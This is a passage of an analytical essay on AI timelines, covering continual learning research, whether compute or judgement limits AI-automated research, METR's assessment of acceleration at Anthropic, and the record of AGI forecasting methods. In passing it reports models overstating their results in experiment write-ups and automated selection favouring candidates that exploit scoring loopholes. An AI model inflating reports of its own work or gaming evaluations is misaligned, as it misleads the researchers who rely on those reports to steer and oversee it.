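The essay's main evidence comes from two designs by Google researchers. Titans adds a small memory network that changes its own weights while the model is in use, mainly in response to surprising input, while the main model stays unchanged. Hope divides the network into parts that update at different speeds, so that the fast parts can learn new information while the slow parts preserve old information. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers.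 An ordinary model that learned in its context window lost the first language when it started on the second. A model with three levels of updating memory kept nearly all of its original skill.

A fine-tuned version of Hope also answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered through 10 million tokens. At 50,000 tokens a day, that is 200 working days. Finding and combining facts in a long text is much easier than learning a job, but the result suggests that a system can hold nearly a year's worth of tokens without a context window that large.

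Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was less impressed. He told Transformer that Google's method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He said a real solution would also require the model to find its own training data in new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. The largest version of Hope had 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, and nobody had tested whether it could acquire new skills in a real setting. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

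The results from Asawa and colleagues raise a deeper problem for the essay's argument. Their systems had their past experience in the context window, yet the best one made only a quarter of the possible improvement. Storing what it learned in the weights would make that gain permanent but would not supply the rest. The best possible score may be out of reach for any learner, so the real shortfall is probably smaller than three quarters. Still, it suggests that the systems need better learning as well as a way to retain what they learn.

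Companies would also have practical reasons to hold back on continued learning. They serve many users with a single set of weights, which is much cheaper than keeping a separate model for each person. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says businesses trust AI partly because it does the same thing today as it did yesterday. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer apply to a model that keeps changing. The essay predicts that the first uses will avoid the cost of separate models for each person, such as regular updates that all users share, or custom models for firms that can afford them.

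Shared updates could get companies a long way without any breakthrough. In *AI 2027*, developers add a new round of training on real work every week and later every day, and a more elegant method replaces this only after AI has sped up research. One reader made a similar argument in reply to Patel's December essay. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, but AI can soon do nearly all the coding, the last 5 to 15 years might take only one to three. Patel had called this idea "super implausible", because AIs without a child's basic learning abilities would have to find a learning algorithm that people had sought for most of a century. A mathematical result from 2026 weakens his objection, since models without lasting memory helped to solve a problem that had been open for 167 years. However, that problem had an exact statement and a way to check the answer, while nobody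 has yet defined exactly what it means to learn like a child.

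## Compute and judgement when AI does AI research

Finding a missing ability is itself AI research, so AI that speeds up research shortens the wait for every missing ability. A forecaster may therefore not need to pick the right bottleneck to get the date roughly right, and picking it doesn't rule out a forecast that is years too late. This doesn't hold if automated research has its own bottleneck, such as too little compute to run experiments, poor judgement in choosing them, or no reliable way to score the results.

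### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and computers run the tests. AI agents can multiply the thinking and coding without adding any chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several uses for which compute might run short: experiments, running the AI researchers themselves, and training the finished model. Most of the dispute is about compute for experiments.

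Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple formula:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress here means the rate at which software improves, and labour and compute are measured as multiples of their usual levels. With weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, ten times the labour on the same compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. This is the constant-elasticity formula in the limit as r approaches 0. If labour and compute are stronger complements, with r = −1 and the same weights, progress is 1 / (0.55/10 + 0.45), or about 2.0, times its usual rate. In that case, no amount of labour can raise it above 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times that rate.

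The last column of the table applies these rates to an ability that would take ten years to find at the ordinary pace. It assumes that research speeds up immediately and stays at the new speed.

| How labour and compute combine | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | Ceiling | Ten-year wait becomes (10 times the labour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (r = 0.5) | 4.8 | 35 | None | 2.1 years |
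| Greenblatt's formula (r = 0) | 3.5 | 12.6 | None | 2.8 years |
| Strong complements (r = −1) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5 years |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |

Ten times the labour also takes more than ten times the staff, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Tadepalli's model of research accounts for this with an exponent below 1 on total research effort. With an invented exponent of 0.7, the 3.5 in the table falls to 2.4.

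### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

So the value of r matters a great deal. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate r from AI companies' spending on compute and staff, and it gave two opposite results.

Economists infer how well one input replaces another from how firms react to prices. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while salaries stay the same, and a company responds by giving each researcher a hundred times more compute. Because 100 is 10 squared, the elasticity of substitution is 2, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

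Suppose the largest training runs also grew a hundredfold in that time, and researchers can learn what they need only from experiments near that size. Each such experiment costs ten times what it used to (a hundred times the computation at a tenth of the price per unit), and each researcher can run exactly as many as before. The company has not substituted one input for the other, so the elasticity of substitution is zero.

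Whitfill and Wu's estimates from real data depend on the model they use. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In their other model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, which makes a software-only intelligence explosion look unlikely.

Much depends, then, on whether small experiments are good enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more in larger training runs. Tests on small models would undervalue those changes. However, agents can get more out of each experiment by catching faults early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that they have a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs.

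The data cannot answer this question, because companies may not pay market prices for compute they get through partnerships with cloud providers, and they pay their staff partly in shares whose value has soared. Whitfill and Wu want to run randomised trials. A company could give some teams more compute, others more agents and others both, then test whether the gain from one depends on having the other.

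### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how much staff used AI, and the company's own data on efficiency gains in pretraining and RL.

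METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The investigators compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. This gave the figure of 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of ordinary progress in one year.

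Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR put AI's share of the current acceleration at perhaps 80%, after ruling out faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom does whole projects on its own.

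In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast by comparison. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

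METR tentatively found no significant bottleneck in sight for the next 12 months, including in compute for experiments and training. This finding is the most useful one for a forecaster and the hardest to check. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. The Indian Express adds that the company declined a small number of METR's requests for data.

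Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. In its favour, the result went against expectations. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, whose August risk report had said that its models had not yet reached the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold for an early warning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

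### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) does the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

Progress in capability comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, since AI may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

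Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the increase needed today is ten times. This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, though METR's reasons for distrusting that figure still apply.

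Her tenfold figure refers to speed, which she compares to a bubble where each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a similar test for a fourfold gain, in which the company should be indifferent between having its AI tools and a world without them where every employee gets four hours for each ordinary hour. When he wrote the post, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were achieving even that.

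An estimate based on code output is more modest. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if a line of code was still worth as much as before. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

Cotra's figures do not fit the r = −1 row of the table. If labour and compute are strong complements and the supply of compute is fixed, research cannot go more than 2.2 times faster, so algorithms could not improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. Either labour replaces compute better than r = −1 implies, or Anthropic's researchers also got more compute.

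### Where the experiments ran

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic got more compute. When AI makes ideas and code cheap, a company has a strong reason to buy more tests. In Greenblatt's formula, a company whose labour becomes K times as productive should also use K times as much research compute, if the price of compute stays the same. Progress is then multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. Doubling progress therefore takes a twofold gain in labour productivity, compared with a 3.5-fold gain when compute is fixed.

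The exponents also imply that 55% of the joint gain comes from AI labour and 45% from compute. METR's 80% therefore splits into 44% from AI labour and 36% from research compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes. This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because training the final model and running experiments are separate uses of chips.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives some of the supporting evidence, including a METR interview with a researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". It also covers the main weakness, the assumption about price. Extra research compute has to come from new chips or from training and customers, and each further chip may cost the company more than the last. AI's share of the joint gain returns to 80% if that cost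 rises about 2.5 times with every doubling, or if Anthropic made less than a third of the adjustment that would have been worthwhile. Tadepalli finds the second case hard to believe of a company that must think about its chips constantly.

The two accounts may differ mainly in what counts as AI's contribution. The extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made ideas easy to generate, so METR could reasonably have credited AI with the results.

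The difference matters more for what happens next. Suppose research takes a third of a company's compute. The company can triple that amount once, by moving all the compute it uses for training and serving customers to research. After that, research compute can grow only as fast as the total. While there is still compute to move, one would expect a year without a visible bottleneck. Many forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report, and Tadepalli's version gives them less reason to assume that the acceleration will keep compounding.

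AI agents that do research use chips too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would take the figure to about $780,000 a day, so growth has to slow down.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. In Greenblatt's formula, these trades are worth it if agents multiply labour by at least 1.3 and 1.7. With r = −1, the figures are 1.5 and 1.7, and this closer agreement weakly suggests that compute and labour are strong complements. Two survey medians are limited evidence, but both implied multipliers are far below 12.

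Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they allocate their compute. A few years of these figures, with experiments and training reported separately, would do much to settle the argument over whether compute or judgement is the bottleneck.

### Choosing the right experiment

Agents that write code quickly may still test the wrong things. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated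 their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, although they already knew of the technique.

The comparison was harsh, since the paper was available because its idea had worked, and most human ideas do not. A good researcher with the same budget and no starting idea might also have produced little. The experiment also covers only one technique, so it shows that these models were not yet reliable inventors but gives little evidence of how far behind people they were.

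*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests judgement more directly. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picked the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

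AI solved famous mathematical problems during the same months, so this kind of judgement did not improve automatically with the ability to prove things. The test has limits, though, because even experts struggle to tell which safety research is good, and research aimed at lowering training costs gets clearer feedback.

Better judgement saves compute, which ties the two shortages together. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. Testing them all takes a hundred experiments per success. A judge who is right 77% of the time about whether an idea will work can screen the ideas first and cut this to about 31. A judge who is right 60% of the time needs about 67. The weaker judge can still make discoveries, but each one takes about twice the compute. This is why cheap ideas alone may not help a company that is short of chips. (Forethought's "paradigm tax" could also make AI a poor judge of its own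 inventions at first.)

The companies report more progress than these tests suggest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one model did the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle incremental work between major shifts in method, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Anthropic later estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

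The 26% is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Counting decisions also gives each one equal weight. If a few choices a year determine whether a new model succeeds, people could make 5% of the decisions and still limit the pace. That would fit METR's view, as McCandlish reported it, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions on its own.

### The case against an explosion

Naam attributes the gap he sees between forecasts and real research to how benchmarks are built. Because a machine has to mark the answers right or wrong, designers leave out messy tasks. He says this biases both the time-horizon chart and the forecasts of imminent superintelligence that extend it. Under those forecasts, AI should be doing tasks next year that take people years.

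OpenAI's internal figures give him some support. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Eight months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% success rate on METR's benchmark for tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models.

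But the same figures show fast improvement. In March the agents had completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Agents can also speed up research without working alone for months, and most of the acceleration METR found came from AI used as an assistant. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published enough detail, so he and METR are largely describing different companies.

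His point about how METR measured the doubling is stronger, because METR's index also consists of tidy tasks. The acceleration could be real for those tasks and much smaller for other work.

Tom Reed, who expects the need for data to slow a takeoff, goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), arguing that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. An automated laboratory can improve quickly at whatever it can score, but many of the abilities in the definition of superintelligence have no good score.

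One reply is that a laboratory does not have to score everything if Forethought is right that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would also work on other jobs. But someone would still have to check that the gain carries over to those jobs.

### Scoring a system that is better than its makers

Any system that improves itself repeatedly produces candidates, scores them and builds on the best one. The scores become unreliable once the candidates are better than the people and tests that judge them. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Observing how a candidate performs in the world is more reliable but can take months.

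Testing more candidate changes to a model does not make up for inaccurate scores. Suppose the changes have true effects that average zero, with a standard deviation of one point, and the test adds random errors with a standard deviation of three points. If a laboratory tries 100 changes and keeps the one with the best score, that change will appear to add about 7.9 points but will really add about 0.8. Using a hundred times the labour to try 10,000 changes raises the true gain to only about 1.2 points, while trying 100 changes with the test's error cut to half a point raises it to 2.2.

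When errors are random, the chosen change still helps on average. Loopholes are worse. If one candidate in a thousand exploits one, a laboratory that tries ten candidates will probably not encounter it, but a laboratory that tries 10,000 will almost certainly select it. This happened in the simulated conference. The inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment are a small version of the same danger, since an automated laboratory would have to base its next experiments on such reports.

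Some measures, such as the result of a chess game, still work when performance exceeds human level. AI research has a few of these, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how much computing it takes to reach a given score. Both are quick to calculate, and neither needs a judge who is cleverer than the model, so the evaluation problem may do little to slow the search for efficient algorithms.

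The problem is more serious for general ability. Prediction scores hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3 while capability rose a great deal, so a laboratory that had selected models on loss alone would have discarded its biggest advance of the period. Broader tests are becoming less reliable too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". A laboratory might discover that its rising scores no longer meant much only when it gave the system work that the tests did not cover.

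## Forecasting methods, what they assume about missing abilities, and their record

Forecasters can publish a date for AGI or superintelligence without knowing which ability AI still lacks, but their method has to include a number that stands in for it. In a compute model, that number is the amount of computation AGI will need. In a time-horizon forecast, it is the length of task that counts as full automation. These numbers are mostly guesses, and changing one can move the date by years.

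### Compute anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Biological Anchors. She estimated how fast effective compute was growing and how much of it AGI would need, then forecast AGI for the date when the supply would reach that requirement. She could measure the growth, but her estimate of the requirement was a weighted average of five guesses.

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. One guess is that AGI needs roughly as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, which Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, puts at 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. Another is that it needs as much as evolution used to produce the brain, for which he gives an upper limit of 10⁴⁵. The first guess, called the lifetime anchor, assumes that AI already learns about as well as a person and lacks only computation. The second, the evolution anchor, assumes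 that researchers may have to search for a good learning algorithm by brute force. The method doesn't estimate memory or judgement separately, because it assumes that they will come with enough compute.

Cotra's median forecast was around 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was nearly right about spending and chip prices but estimated algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when it turned out to be about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models and assumed that progress towards AGI would be slower. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

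The error can shift the forecast by about five years. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times today's effective compute, and physical compute grows 3.6 times a year. AGI is then about 15 years away if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and just under ten if they improve by 200%. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, in which AI does part of the research, gave a median about ten years earlier than Cotra's. With newer data, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

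That group thinks the brain-based method has a surprisingly good record, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict it for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Erdil treats the human brain as proof that four conditions are enough for AI to match people: enough compute to run the system, enough compute to train it, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, and a good enough learning algorithm. In March 2025 he judged that, for most tasks, AI met every condition except the last, so his method treats all the missing abilities as one missing algorithm. He then assumed that finding the algorithm would take between the computation researchers had already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three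 of those fifteen powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of finding it by then. He halved this because the model might be wrong, then said the real figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

His broader point, which applies to every other method too, is that extending a trend works well for tasks that AI can already do a little, and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. The table did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, which had all become central uses of AI by 2025.

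### Expert surveys and prediction markets

A survey median combines the views of many researchers, each with their own idea of which abilities are missing. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines better than humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. According to Sarma and colleagues, the same questions had given 2060 and 2164 a year before, so the two dates became 13 and 48 years earlier.

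AI Futures Project describes the later date as the point when all occupations become fully *automatable*, so the time businesses need to adopt the machines may not explain the gap between the two dates. If respondents understood it that way, their answers nearly contradict each other, because an occupation is made of tasks. The wording of a question can also shift the dates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, researchers answer differently when asked for the chance of AGI by a given year than when asked for the year that matches a given chance.

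Surveys of this kind have now been clearly wrong about one milestone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but it happened in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of this happening by 2040 and another quarter gave 30%. The more optimistic group was closer, but its estimate still allowed 15 years for a result that came after about one year.

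Prediction markets and forecasting sites react faster than surveys. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But a site needs a checkable rule for when AGI has arrived, and any such rule leaves out some of what people mean by the term. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the dates too early. They also think the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and compute models is a stronger signal than any one method gives. That is reasonable up to a point, but the forecasts are not fully independent, because the people behind them follow the same news.

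### Ability scores

Khoja named the missing abilities and judged each one separately. He gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030, that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on *A Definition of AGI*. A model with full marks on nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%, so his threshold requires more than half marks for memory storage. His forecast therefore depends largely on one breakthrough in continual learning.

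It also contains a less visible guess about vision. Khoja and Hiscott report that scores on a test of spatial reasoning rose from 44% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 71% for GPT-5 in August 2025, against 89% for people. A forecaster can extend that trend. On a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, which left no trend to extend, but Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to be enough there too.

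Khoja's two probabilities, from October 2025, also imply that he gave little weight to a hidden blocker. A 50% chance by the end of 2028 is about 20% a year. If the breakthrough has not come by then, reaching 80% by the end of 2030 takes a chance of about 37% in each of the next two years. His yearly chance therefore rises as time passes without success. A forecaster who took a hidden blocker seriously would lower the yearly chance over time, because each year of failure would make a blocker more likely. The forecast is not due for two years, and nobody has published the new scores that would show whether it is on course.

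### How the AI Futures Model uses time horizons

The best-known forecast based on time horizons comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Their model starts with METR's estimates of how long a software task AI can complete 80% of the time, and extends the trend until the tasks are long enough to count as full automation of coding. They call a system at that level an automated coder, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming.

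The model then estimates how long AI would take to match the best human researchers in research judgement. Such a system is called a "superhuman AI researcher" and can replace the rest of the research staff. The next stages are AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional. In some simulations the last stages take months, and in others progress stalls until more compute is available.

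Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to qualify as an automated coder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked, "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" A century is about 1,200 times as long as a month, or about ten doublings. The choice between them moves the forecast date by more than three years if the horizon doubles every four months, and by about six years if it doubles every seven months, METR's longer-run estimate.

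Any allowance for missing abilities is implicit in this number. METR's tasks provide little evidence about whether AI can remember a year of work, choose a good project or coordinate with colleagues. A forecaster who thinks these abilities matter can only require a longer horizon or adjust the forecast separately afterwards. Lifland did the latter in December 2025, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. Kokotajlo thought continual learning and data efficiency were the two most plausible weaknesses of current AI, but he left his median unchanged, partly because he doubted that AI research needed either.

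The shape of the curve matters as much as the threshold. The group expects each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite one. When Kokotajlo replaced this curve with a steady exponential and kept his other settings, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster four-month doubling time of recent models, the steady exponential gave 2030.

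The December model gave dates three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*, and the group says that changes to the model accounted for more of this than new evidence did. Lifland's version moved by five years:

- two years because AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding,
- one year because the old model had left out compute for experiments,
- one year because compute and staff would grow more slowly, and
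- one year because of other revised estimates.

The old model had also contained a bug that exaggerated the speed-up from AI, and had wrongly assumed that research would not get harder.

### The forecasts of 2026

The group updated its forecasts three times in 2026. The table gives median dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
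|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double steadily every four months, this shortens the forecast by about six months. He had also lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He made both changes because he had seen better models, but only the doubling time can be checked against a trend, since the cut in the required horizon was a judgement about how useful such a model would be.

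By August the group was less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would mean that AI could do all the coding. They now preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at the leading companies were working at twice their normal speed, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder corresponded to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

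This method's forecast depends less on the threshold than on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, as the group's full model does, adds under four months. A METR study had found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up at four times. The same calculation would give 2030 with a speed-up of 1.04 and the autumn of 2027 with a speed-up of four.

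A third method extrapolated the growth of AI companies' revenue. The crudest version, from December 2025, assumed that revenue of $20 billion would multiply by 4.1 each year, reaching $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The August model instead linked revenue to ability, using a guess at the revenue that would go with an automated coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the settings for all of them, and the group admitted that it might have leaned towards answers it already believed.

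The forecast ranges were still very wide. Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a range from January 2027 to January 2050. He suggested in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the bottleneck might be "epistemics and alignment", meaning roughly whether AI reasons honestly and does what its users want. If technical skill is of little use without these, and they improve more slowly, the speed-up will grow more slowly.

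METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, which put progress there at 1.9 times its historical rate, with about 80% of the extra 0.9 due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

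The largest single reason the December 2025 model gave later dates was its prediction that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, the inferred speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which came from the group's earlier, uncorrected model. The corrections may have been right, since research does get harder, but the corrected model predicted this speed-up less accurately than the earlier one.

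METR's measurement could also be wrong. Suppose an index like METR's would show a speed-up this large one time in ten when the real one was smaller. A forecaster who fully trusted the model's 4% would give the speed-up about a 29% chance of being real. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the error was in their model. They tried several explanations but could not settle on one.

They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive, using the model and five simpler methods. In the model, they kept only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating recent progress in research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff-reported speed-ups gave mid-2028. The February date rests on the runs that were least likely under the model, so it is only as reliable as the rest of the model.

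All these estimates assume that models' research judgement will keep improving. In early results from P-Zero Research, which the group used in August, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research decisions whose outcomes can be checked. Models did much worse at judging safety proposals, where no such check exists. If the decisions that matter most to an AI company are more like judging safety proposals, the forecast dates are too early.

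Others who use similar evidence are more cautious. Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report after failing to react to earlier signs. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the AI Futures Model to eight settings and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. He made that forecast before most of the year's news, so the date would probably be earlier now.

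### How the project graded *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by the time the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He kept the scenario in 2027 because he still thought that was the single most likely year. The scenario describes one possible course of events, and the group can measure how far ahead of or behind it actual events are.

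*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. New data raised the estimate to 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

The average covers very different results:

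| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (from 72%) | 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain |
| OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| Length of coding tasks, on the curve in the published graph | 66% of the predicted pace |
| Length of coding tasks, on a typical curve from the same model | 104% of the predicted pace |

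The two grades for coding tasks differ because the published graph contained an error. Judged by the graph alone, AI had fallen well behind, but the group can say it was on schedule.

Second Thoughts objects that the speed-up of AI research, the quantity that matters most for the scenario, had reached only 17% of its predicted value, and that the 65% came mostly from things like benchmarks and data centres. The reply was that revenue had since passed the prediction. By November the group estimated that the research speed-up was also ahead of the scenario. Part of that reversal is real, but part may come from a change of measure. The February grade was based on the group's own estimate of how much AI helped, while the November one was inferred from METR's measurement of overall progress.

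### Do benchmark horizons overstate real work?

One criticism of time horizons is that they are measured on tasks nobody is paid to do. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the benchmark with figures that companies have published about their own research. Inside Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for vague requests and faulty tools. He calculates that the benchmark trend gives horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, or six to nine hours.

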